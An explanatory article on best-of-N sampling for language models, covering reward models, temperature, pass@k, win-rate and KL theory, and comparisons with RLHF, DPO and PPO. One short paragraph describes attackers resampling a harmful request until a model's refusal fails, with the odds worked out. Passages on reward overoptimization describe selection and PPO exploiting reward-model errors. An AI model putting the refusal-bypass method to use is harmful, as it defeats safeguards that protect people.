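# Best-of-N sampling: why picking the best of many samples is hard to beat

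## What is best-of-N sampling, and what does it need to work?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without changing the model. It draws N independent answers to the same prompt, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. Researchers use it to bring a chatbot's answers closer to what people prefer and to solve mathematics and programming problems. They also compare more elaborate methods against it.

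In the notation of Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, the method returns the sample y that maximizes r(y), where r is the scoring function. The steps are:

1. Sample N responses to the prompt, each independently of the others.
2. Compute a score for every response.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the rest.

Suppose the prompt is: "Pens come in packs of three, and a pack costs 2 dollars. What do twelve pens cost?" The right answer is 8 dollars. With N = 4, a model might produce the following samples.

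| Sample | Reasoning | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 pens times 2 dollars | 24 dollars | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4 packs times 2 dollars | 8 dollars | 2.1 |
| 3 | 12 divided by 2 | 6 dollars | 1.5 |
| 4 | 12 pens times 2 dollars | 24 dollars | −0.3 |

Best-of-4 returns sample 2. A user who drew only the first sample would have got an answer of 24 dollars. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all or adding ten to each doesn't change the choice. The procedure doesn't check whether the scores are right. If the scorer overrated sample 3 because of its phrasing and gave it 2.2, the user would get an answer of 6 dollars.

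### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. One different token early on can change the rest of the answer, so the same model can arrive at 8 dollars in one sample and 24 dollars in another.

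The sampling temperature, T, sets how randomly the software picks each token. The software divides the model's raw token scores by T before converting them to probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1 have 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the N samples are practically identical and choosing among them doesn't help.

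Raising the temperature makes samples more varied but less reliable. *CarBoN* (2025) reports results at sixteen temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6, with N up to 64, for a small Llama model on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems. Lower temperatures generally gave higher accuracy, but extra samples added little at the very lowest ones, and accuracy dropped sharply at 1.6.

The best temperature tends to rise with the number of attempts. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, got their best results at T = 0 for one attempt per problem and at T = 0.7 for a hundred. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) cites a similar pattern for Codex, an early code-writing model, with a best temperature of about 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

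The best temperature rises with the number of attempts because results are averaged over many problems. On any single problem, the temperature that is best for one attempt is also best for a hundred, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out, so the usual explanation that a larger budget rewards variety is incomplete. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the success rate on an easy problem from 90% to 70% and raises it on a hard one from 1% to 3%. With one attempt per problem, the low temperature does better, averaging 45.5% against 36.5%. With a hundred attempts, the easy problem is almost certain to be solved at either temperature, but the chance of solving the hard one is 63% at the low temperature and 95% at the high one.

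A batch can mix samples drawn at different temperatures, but *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that this typically brings only a modest gain over a single temperature suited to the number of samples. Users cannot always set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores the temperature parameter.

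### Reward models and preferences

The samples come from a reference model, which is often a pretrained model that developers have trained further on examples of the task, such as the Reddit summarizer in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). For a summarizer, the true reward is how good the summary is, but no program measures that directly, so a reward model serves as a proxy. A reward model is a learned scorer, commonly a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.

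Developers usually fit reward models to comparisons, because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of such choices. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The second answer was the preferred one. The Bradley-Terry model links a choice of this kind to the scores:

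P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. In the pen example, the gap of 0.6 between samples 2 and 3 gives 65%, and the gap of 1.7 between samples 2 and 1 gives 85%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the absolute level of a score carries no information. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) cautions that raw scores are not comparable from one prompt to another. This isn't a problem for best-of-N, because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

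A reward model never matches human judgment perfectly, partly because the judgments are noisy. In the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues, hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The reward model also favored longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about three-quarters of the time, while the larger reward model ranked it higher about two-thirds of the time.

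Reward models are also used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the reference model to produce high-scoring answers but penalizes it for drifting too far from its original behavior. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures in nats how far one distribution of outputs has moved from another. If the reference model answers yes half the time and no half the time, a model that always answers yes has a KL divergence from it of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In the PRISM case, it would make the Ramaphosa answer more likely relative to the Zuma answer than it was under the reference model. Best-of-N doesn't change the model, but it also shifts the distribution of answers that reach the user, by an amount that Stiennon and colleagues calculated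 from N alone.

Evaluators commonly compare two methods by win rate, the share of prompts on which one method's output is preferred to the other's, with ties counting half. A method with 60 wins, 10 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 65%. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that win rate is a more meaningful target than average true reward when people can only compare answers, because nobody observes the true reward as a number.

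### A good answer must be there, and the selector must find it

For tasks with right and wrong answers, a verifier can judge each attempt. The verifier may be a set of unit tests, a proof checker, or a model trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The statistic for these tasks is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10% chance of success per attempt becomes about 65% over ten attempts. Coverage is the average of pass@k over a set of tasks.

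In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw a batch of more than k samples, count the correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k contain at least one correct sample. If two of ten samples are correct and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain no correct sample, so the estimate is 78%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) separates two conditions for repeated sampling to work. A correct answer has to be among the samples (coverage), and the selector has to pick it out (precision). Eight Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the competitive programming problems in the CodeContests set, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage was zero, so no selector could have helped. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lacked precision instead when tested on 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions. Its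 coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, but the largest gain in accuracy from majority voting or a reward model over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

That coverage figure probably overstates the model's ability somewhat. A sample counts as correct if its final answer matches, whatever the reasoning, and over thousands of tries some matches will be lucky. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that got 0.27% of MATH problems right on one attempt, reached 57% with 10,000, and it is hard to believe that correct reasoning produced much of that. Even so, the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers is more than fifty points, too wide for luck to be the obvious explanation, so most of the remaining difficulty is in selecting the right sample.

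Different selectors need different information. A reward model needs only the text of the answers, so it works for essays and advice as well as for sums. A majority vote needs no scorer and returns the most common final answer. In the pen example, it returns the wrong answer, 24 dollars, which got two votes while two other answers got one each. Voting fails whenever a particular wrong answer is more common than the correct one, and it has no obvious use where no two answers are alike. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) notes that if a reward model's scores are inaccurate, a larger N can make the result worse, a problem called reward overoptimization.

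A verifier such as a proof checker, where one exists, is a nearly perfect selector. An oracle is a perfect one because it checks samples against the benchmark's own answer key or tests. In the pen example it picks sample 2, and it would do so even if sample 2 were the only correct answer in ten thousand. Accuracy under oracle selection equals coverage, so it is an upper limit for other selectors rather than a result users can expect.

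The same published result can be a verifier figure or an oracle figure, depending on whether the user has a way to check answers. Brown and colleagues also tested SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues that a model must fix by editing code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% when it had 250 attempts and any success counted. Fixes were checked with each repository's test suite, which Brown and colleagues treat as an automatic verifier. A programmer with a new bug usually doesn't yet have a test that can confirm the right fix, so for that programmer the 56% is an oracle figure.

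### What it costs

Every query takes N generations and N scorings. The samples are independent, so a server can produce them in parallel, but Amini and colleagues point out that total throughput still falls by a factor of N. The wait is also longer than for a single answer, because a batch finishes only when its longest response does. Jacobson and colleagues add that some of the samples must queue on a full server.

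Best-of-N sampling requires no training of the language model. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) note in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* that it also works on a model whose weights are inaccessible, and that developers need to update only the reward model when preferences change. Reinforcement learning instead requires the extra computation up front. Stiennon and colleagues used roughly 320 GPU-days to train their model of 6.7 billion parameters, after which each answer took one generation. A service with heavy traffic will tend to prefer reinforcement learning, while someone with a few hard questions will tend to prefer best-of-N.

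Many samples from a cheap model can also cost less than one from an expensive model. At 2024 prices, five DeepSeek attempts per issue covered 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while Brown and colleagues paid $39 for single GPT-4o attempts that solved 24%. The DeepSeek figure again assumes an oracle to pick among the five.

### Where it came from and where it is used

Choosing among a model's candidates is older than large language models. *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking* (Charniak and Johnson, 2005) applied it to parsing, which means recovering the grammatical structure of a sentence. A parser listed its 50 most probable analyses of each sentence, and a second model with over a million features reranked them. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the hand-made analysis, the parser's first choice scored 89.7, the reranker's choice 91.0,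 and the best analysis on the list 96.8. The reranker therefore gained 1.3 of the 7.1 points available. The candidates were the parser's top 50 rather than random draws, but there was already a gap between the best candidate and the one selected.

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N in 2020 to test scoring functions. With each function, they picked the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 summaries and asked people how good it was. Selecting by their reward models gave clearly better summaries than selecting by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

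A year later, Cobbe and colleagues applied the idea to school math. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each one by whether its final answer was right, and trained a verifier on the labels. For each new problem, the system sampled another 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as using a model thirty times larger would have.

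Best-of-N is now the baseline that RLHF and DPO have to beat when the goal is to satisfy human preferences, often with the same reward model scoring the samples. It also applies to agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps. For an agent, each sample is a rollout, a complete attempt at the task. Anyone who redesigns an agent's harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model) has to show that the new version does better than running the old agent several times and picking the best attempt.

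Attackers can use best-of-N sampling to get past a model's refusals. They send the same harmful request many times and can easily tell which replies are not refusals. If a model refuses 99 times in 100 and the tries are independent, 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one compliant reply.

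## How much does choosing among N samples gain, and why is the gain so reliable?

The gain from best-of-N can be predicted without running an experiment, unlike the gain from most ways of improving a language model. When the same score is used to pick the winner and to measure quality, N alone determines, to a close approximation, both the win rate over a single sample and how far the outputs move from the reference model. The model, the prompt and the scale of the rewards make almost no difference.

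### From rewards to ranks

If we sample the reference model a great many times on one prompt, we can give each response a rank u, the share of those samples that score below it. A response with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the samples. We assume for now that no two responses have the same score, which is nearly true of long answers.

The ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 however the rewards are distributed. By definition, a tenth of the samples rank below 0.1, half rank below 0.5, and in general a fraction u of them rank below u.

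Best-of-N returns the response with the highest reward, which is also the one with the highest rank. The highest of N ranks lies below u only if all N of them do, and since the samples are independent, the probability of that is u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

N u^(N−1)

For N = 1 the density is flat. For N = 4 it is 4u³, which equals 0.5 at the median and 4 at the top. Best-of-4 therefore returns median responses half as often as the reference model does, and the best responses four times as often. The chance that the winner comes from the top tenth is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. With 16 samples it is 81%.

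Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, obtain both the win rate and the KL divergence from this density. A response of rank u beats a fresh sample from the reference model with probability u, so the win rate is simply the winner's average rank:

∫ u · N u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1), integrating from 0 to 1

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this without calculus. Suppose we draw N + 1 samples, assign N of them to best-of-N and leave one for the reference model. Each sample is equally likely to be the best, so the reference model's sample is the best with probability 1/(N + 1).

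The KL divergence is the average, over the outputs of best-of-N, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. A response of rank u has become N u^(N−1) times as likely, and the logarithm of that is log N + (N−1) log u. The first term is a constant. For the second, integration by parts gives an average log u of −1/N. Adding the two gives

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

Stiennon and colleagues used this formula in their summarization work. The table gives both quantities for several values of N, along with the chance that the winning sample is in the top 1% of the reference model's outputs.

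| N | Win rate over one sample | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a top-1% response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 2% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 4% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | over 99.9% |

Most of the gain in win rate comes from the first few samples. The best of four already wins 80% of comparisons with a single ordinary sample, and the next 996 samples add only 20 points. Those extra samples still help, as the last column shows, but this comparison is too easy to show it. The KL divergence also grows slowly, by less than 0.7 nats per doubling of N.

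### When only a few answers are possible

The derivation assumed that samples don't tie. A model asked for the capital of France will give much the same answer every time, so both formulas give values that are too high. Beirami and colleagues prove that N/(N+1) and log N − (N−1)/N are in general only upper bounds, although many earlier papers treated the KL formula as exact.

Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher reward. Best-of-N returns 1 unless all N samples are 0, so it returns 1 with probability 1 − 1/2^N. The KL divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, for any N, but the formula gives 5.91 for N = 1,000. The win rate can't exceed 75%, because half of the reference model's outputs are also 1 and count as ties.

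In another example, a model has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. Best-of-4 returns the worst output only if all four samples are the worst one, which happens 0.8% of the time. It returns the best output 34.4% of the time, because the probability that none of the four samples is the best one is 0.9^4, or 65.6%. The win rate is 71.7% instead of 80%, and the KL divergence is 0.45 nats instead of 0.64.

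The error is negligible if every response is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that when no response has a probability above δ, the KL formula is off by at most 2N(N−1)δ nats and the win rate by at most (N−1)δ/2. With N = 16 and δ at one in a million, that is about 0.0005 nats and less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A reply of several sentences is usually far less probable than one in a million, so the formulas are safe to use for essays, summaries and chat. For short answers, Beirami and colleagues propose estimating the KL divergence using the reference model's probability for the returned response. They conjecture, but have not proved, that on average this estimate never falls below the true value. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with this.

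*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the KL bound to infinite sets of outputs and shows that the formula is exact when rewards vary continuously and no two outputs have the same reward. Since the formula can only overstate how far best-of-N moves from the reference model, published comparisons that use it are, if anything, slightly unfair to best-of-N.

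### Close to the best possible win rate

A high win rate is easy to get if the model may change in any way. Developers usually want to raise the win rate while changing the model as little as possible, because a model that stays near the reference model is likely to keep its other abilities. Gui and colleagues therefore ask which policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to responses) has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence from the reference model.

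The answer takes three steps. The win rate is the average rank, so the task is to make the average of u large while paying a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence:

maximize E[u] − β · KL(policy, reference model)

We next define a comparison policy that multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(u/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The objective then equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the chosen policy and this comparison policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is the comparison policy itself, which Gui and colleagues call an exponential tilting of the reference model. With c = 1/β, it multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), whereas best-of-N multiplies it by a factor proportional to u^(N−1).

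These factors look different, but they lead to nearly the same win rate. At the KL divergence of best-of-2, the optimal policy wins 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. For best-of-4, the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%, and for best-of-16 they agree to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. Gui and colleagues find that the gap is largest at N = 2 and is below one percentage point even there. The best-of-N factor, u^(N−1), equals e^((N−1) log u). Close to u = 1, log u is almost exactly u − 1, so this factor is nearly exponential in u, like the optimal policy's. The gap shrinks as N grows because nearly all the selected responses then have ranks close to 1, where the two factors are similar.

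In the three-output example, two quite different policies perform almost equally well. The optimal policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-4 returns the worst, middle and best outputs about 4%, 55% and 41% of the time, while best-of-4 returns them 1%, 65% and 34% of the time. The optimal policy's win rate is 72.4%, and best-of-4's is 71.7%.

Best-of-N is near-optimal for a given KL divergence, but that doesn't mean it makes the best use of compute. Beirami and colleagues compare it with rewind-and-repeat, which keeps sampling until a response reaches a set reward. If the threshold admits the top quarter of responses, rewind-and-repeat needs four draws on average, the same as best-of-4, and its win rate is 87.5% instead of 80%. But its KL divergence is 1.39 nats, more than twice that of best-of-4. With a threshold loose enough to match best-of-4's KL divergence, its win rate is only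 73.5%. A user who cares only about the score per sample drawn would do better with rewind-and-repeat, provided they know where to set the threshold for each prompt.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of unwanted change. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length between trained models that their estimates of KL divergence didn't reflect.

### The gain in reward units

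The win rate counts narrow and large wins equally. If a model's samples are nearly equal in quality, best-of-16 still wins 94% of comparisons by the score used to select the sample, but the user hardly benefits. Measuring the size of the improvement requires knowing how the rewards are distributed.

Suppose the samples' scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N samples then beats the mean by an average of 1.03σ for N = 4, 1.77σ for N = 16 and 2.51σ for N = 100. The gain grows slowly because the chance that a sample exceeds the mean by t standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of N samples lies about where this chance is one in N, which gives a gain of about σ√(2 log N). This approximation describes the trend for large N but is too high at practical values, giving 3.03σ instead of 2.51σ for N = 100. Going from 4 samples to 1,000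 takes 250 times as much sampling and about triples the gain.

A different method couldn't do much better with the same KL divergence. Mroueh proves that if the reference model's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average reward of any policy exceeds that of the reference model by at most

σ √(2 · KL)

The limit applies to reinforcement learning as much as to best-of-N, and a better algorithm can't raise it. A larger gain is possible only if the reference model has a heavier upper tail, meaning that it occasionally produces something exceptionally good.

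RLHF trains toward the policy with the highest average reward for its KL divergence. Like the policy with the highest win rate, this ideal policy is an exponential tilt, but it uses the reward r instead of the rank u, multiplying each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). If rewards are normally distributed, the tilt shifts the bell curve toward higher rewards without changing its width, and the gain equals Mroueh's limit. The next table compares this ideal policy with best-of-N at the same KL divergence, for normally distributed rewards.

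| N | Average gain, best-of-N | Average gain, ideal RLHF | Win rate, best-of-N | Win rate, ideal RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.62σ | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Best-of-N gets between 91% and 94% of the largest possible gain in average reward, and from N = 4 upward it has a higher win rate than the tilt by reward. Which policy is better depends on whether the size of a reward difference matters. Where people have only said which of two answers they prefer, Gui and colleagues consider the win rate the natural target. If the reward has a real unit, such as money saved, a large win should count for more than a small one, so the tilt by reward is the right choice.

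### Long outputs

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning also converge as outputs get longer, at least in simplified models of language. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) consider a model that produces m tokens, each drawn independently from the same distribution. The reward is the sum of a fixed score for each token. They limit reinforcement learning to a KL divergence of δ nats per token, or mδ in total. Best-of-N gets N = e^(mδ) samples. Its KL divergence is at most log N, so it stays within the same limit.

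In this setting the reward depends only on how often each token occurs. For long outputs of m tokens, the chance that the reference model produces token frequencies at a KL divergence of δ from its usual ones shrinks roughly as e^(−mδ). So e^(mδ) samples should include about one such output and are unlikely to include anything more unusual. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both select the highest-scoring frequencies within that range, so they reach the same result. Yang and colleagues also prove that any policy that stays within the KL limit and nearly matches the optimal average reward must be close to the optimal policy. They conclude that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the ideal reinforcement learning solution, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

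The theorem concerns a limit, but best-of-N can closely match the optimal policy well before that limit. In an example with three kinds of token, ten tokens per output and about three samples, the average token frequencies under the two policies were already very close. Yang and colleagues also tested randomly generated distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs. The KL divergence between the two policies stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. It stayed below 0.5 nats when there were fewer than ten possible outputs.

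The theorem is less informative about a chatbot that draws 16 samples, because the required N grows exponentially with answer length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer requires about 22,000 samples, and a 1,000-token answer requires e^100, which is infeasible. In practice N stays fixed while answers vary in length, so the rank argument, which holds for any N and any length, is more useful.

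Real tokens also depend on the ones before them. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) study a model in which the next token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward is the sum of scores for short stretches of text, as a penalty for repetition would be. They prove that best-of-N and KL-constrained reinforcement learning still converge, again with N = e^(mδ). This makes it less likely that the equivalence depends on assuming independent tokens. The result doesn't cover rewards that depend on an answer as a whole, such as whether a proof is valid, since a single wrong step can invalidate the proof.

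The best-of-N and RLHF policies can also coincide exactly for a single draw, without taking any limit. Best-of-N multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to u^(N−1) and RLHF by one proportional to exp(r/β), so the policies are the same if the reward equals β(N−1) log u plus a constant. Such rewards have a fixed maximum, and responses become exponentially rarer as the reward falls below it. Language models don't satisfy the condition exactly because their outputs are discrete, but for a uniform distribution over d outputs with rewards of this form, the remaining KL divergence between the policies shrinks as 1/d². With ten samples and a hundred outputs, it is about 0.00002 nats.

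### Why the gain is so reliable

The gain is reliable partly because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, while RLHF is also sensitive to their size. Suppose one response in a thousand has a reward of 20 and all the others have a reward of 0. With β = 2, the ideal RLHF policy gives the high-scoring response 96% of the time. If all the rewards are halved and β stays the same, that figure drops to 13%. Best-of-16 returns the high-scoring response 1.6% of the time in both cases. Developers can adjust β to the scale of their reward model, but they have to find the right value, and a few extreme scores can make that value unsuitable.

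In this example RLHF gains far more than best-of-N if the reward of 20 is deserved, and does far more damage if the reward model is wrong. Best-of-N limits both the gain and the damage, because the factor N u^(N−1) is never larger than N. The bound also holds for discrete outputs and for whole classes of output, such as all replies containing an insult. Best-of-N can return such a reply only if it draws one, and the chance that at least one of N samples belongs to the class is at most N times the chance for a single sample. If the reference model produces something once in a million replies, best-of-16 produces it at most 16 times in a million, no matter how high the reward model scores it.

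A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection. The KL divergence of best-of-16 is 1.84 nats. Another policy within 1.84 nats of the reference model could produce a one-in-a-million output about 16% of the time, by moving that much probability onto one response. Two policies with the same KL divergence can have very different risks of rare, strange behavior. The factor-N bound weakens as N grows, though. If the reward model gives its highest scores to responses with a flaw that affects one in a thousand, best-of-1,000 will return a flawed response 63% of the time.

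Best-of-N also doesn't train the language model, so there is no training run to go wrong. The tables above describe the ideal RLHF solution, which an actual training run has to approach through many small updates. The developer must estimate the KL divergence from a limited number of samples, and Gui and colleagues warn that the optimizer can exploit errors in that estimate. With best-of-N, the choice of N caps the KL divergence without any estimate, and every output comes from the intended distribution. Yang and colleagues point out that best-of-N often beats models trained by reinforcement learning in published experiments, even though by definition no policy can have a higher average reward than the optimal reinforcement learning solution at the same KL divergence. The trained models must have fallen short of that optimum, probably because of these difficulties in training.

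Finally, adding a sample to a batch can't lower its highest score, whereas a training run comes with no comparable guarantee. Mroueh states the best-of-N guarantee for the whole distribution, with rewards at least as high as the reference model's at every percentile.

### The guarantees concern the score, not the quality

Everything so far treats the selector's score as the measure of success. A program that scored responses at random would also make best-of-16 win 94% of comparisons by its own scores, but human readers would prefer its choices only half the time. Even an accurate reward model wouldn't produce a 94% win rate with human judges, because their judgments are noisy.

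The reward model determines how much of the gain in score is a gain in true reward, and drawing more samples can lower the true reward. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among a small Llama model's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. As N grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512, even though the scores of the selected answers could only have gone up.

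## How does it compare with training a model on human preferences?

Between 2020 and 2023, four research teams compared best-of-N directly with models trained on human preferences. Best-of-N did better in one comparison, equally well in another, and equally well or slightly worse in the rest. The models are now several generations old, so the win rates are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons the results differed still apply.

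Stiennon and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and write paragraph-length answers with references. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO and used best-of-N as a baseline. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested several preference-learning methods on everyday instructions.

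All four teams used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for reinforcement learning, with the usual KL penalty. PPO repeatedly samples answers from the current model, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the weights slightly toward answers that scored better than expected.

| Study and task | Starting model | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | GPT-3 type, 1.3 billion parameters | Hired labelers | Similar quality at equal average reward |
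| Nakano and colleagues, web answers | GPT-3, 175 billion | Hired labelers | Win rate over the starting model: best-of-64 68%, PPO 58% |
| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | GPT-J | GPT-4 | Win rate over human-written summaries: DPO 61%, PPO 57%, best-of-N below DPO |
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | Pythia, 2.8 billion | GPT-4 | DPO as good as best-of-128 or better |
| Dubois and colleagues, instructions | LLaMA, 7 billion | Crowdworkers | Win rate over OpenAI's Davinci003: PPO 55.1%, best-of-N 50.7%, starting model 44.3% |

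The value of N in the last row is uncertain. Dubois and colleagues give it as 1,024 in their main results, but they later label what seems to be the same figure "best-of-16". The gap between PPO and best-of-N is also less than two standard errors if we treat the two win rates as independent.

### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO aims at the same ideal policy as RLHF, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Rafailov and colleagues solved that relation for the reward:

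r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z

Here π is the ideal policy's probability for the response, π_ref is the reference model's, and Z is the rescaling constant for the prompt. Z is too expensive to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so Z cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]))

DPO adjusts the language model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula. In the pen example, a reward gap of 0.6 corresponded to a 65% preference. To produce that gap with β = 0.1, a common setting, training must multiply the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by e^6, or about 400.

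In the dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model for comparison. They tried one released by other developers, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO instead, so this row of the table doesn't compare selection with RLHF. They also found that best-of-N stopped improving at roughly 64 to 128 samples. This is unsurprising because, when scores are normally distributed, going from 64 to 128 samples raises the best score by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

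### Why WebGPT and AlpacaFarm disagree

The WebGPT result is the most favorable to best-of-N. The starting model had learned from about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a text-based browser, and the reward model from about 16,000 comparisons between answers. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, win rates of 68% and 58% against the same opponent imply that people would prefer best-of-64 to the PPO model about 61% of the time. (Nakano and colleagues call the method rejection sampling. Nathan Lambert (2025), in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses that term for fine-tuning a model on the selected samples, as Meta did for Llama 2.)

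Nakano and colleagues suggest four reasons for the difference:

- Sixty-four attempts use more computation than one.
- Web searches are unpredictable, and with many attempts the system can visit more sites and judge the findings afterward.
- The reward model had learned mostly from outputs of the starting model and of best-of-N, so PPO may have exploited its errors more easily.
- PPO requires tuning, which best-of-N doesn't.

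The AlpacaFarm result makes the third reason less convincing as a general explanation. Dubois and colleagues trained their reward model only on outputs of the starting model, which should also have favored best-of-N, yet PPO did better. The second reason fits both results, because AlpacaFarm involved no browsing. Tuning may also matter, since they first searched for good PPO settings with cheap simulated judges, then trained on human preferences within the ranges they had found. If they did use 1,024 samples, best-of-N may also have been past its peak, because win rates with human judges eventually fell as they optimized harder against the reward model.

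The starting model needs tuning as well. Nakano and colleagues adjusted its sampling temperature and number of training passes, and this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and PPO. Without this tuning, the comparison would have overstated what reinforcement learning adds.

### Three ways to match the methods

The WebGPT result can favor either side, depending on which quantity the comparison holds equal.

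| Matched quantity | Comparison | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, at most about 12 nats | Best-of-64: 68% at 3.2 nats. PPO: 58% at about 12 nats | Best-of-N |
| Inference cost, one sample per question | Starting model: 50%. PPO: 58% | PPO |
| Inference cost, 64 samples per question | Best-of-64 from the starting model or from the PPO model | About equal |
| Total cost | One training run, or 63 extra samples for every question | Depends on the number of questions |

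Stiennon and colleagues found that PPO moves much farther from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N does for the same average reward. They didn't publish the human ratings behind their finding that the two methods produce outputs of similar quality, but their labeled data include 1,186 direct comparisons between three pairs of policies. They probably chose the pairs to have similar rewards.

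| Best-of-N policy | KL divergence (nats) | PPO policy in the same pair | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 8 | 1.2 | Strong KL penalty | 3.8 |
| N = 64 | 3.2 | Medium KL penalty | 9.4 |
| N = 512 | 5.2 | Weak KL penalty | 19.0 |

The final PPO model from Stiennon and colleagues, with 6.7 billion parameters, reached 14 nats. Best-of-N would need about 3.3 million samples per summary to move that far. The gap in the table may be somewhat too large, because they drew the best-of-N samples at a temperature of 0.7 and the formula leaves out the shift this causes.

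The ideal RLHF policy gets more reward per nat than best-of-N, so much of the KL divergence in these PPO runs must have come from changes that didn't raise the reward. Loss of variety is a likely cause. A model that always returns one particular summary has a KL divergence equal to the negative logarithm of that summary's original probability. If the summary has 30 tokens and the reference model gave each one a probability of 37%, the KL divergence is about 30 nats, even if the summary is mediocre.

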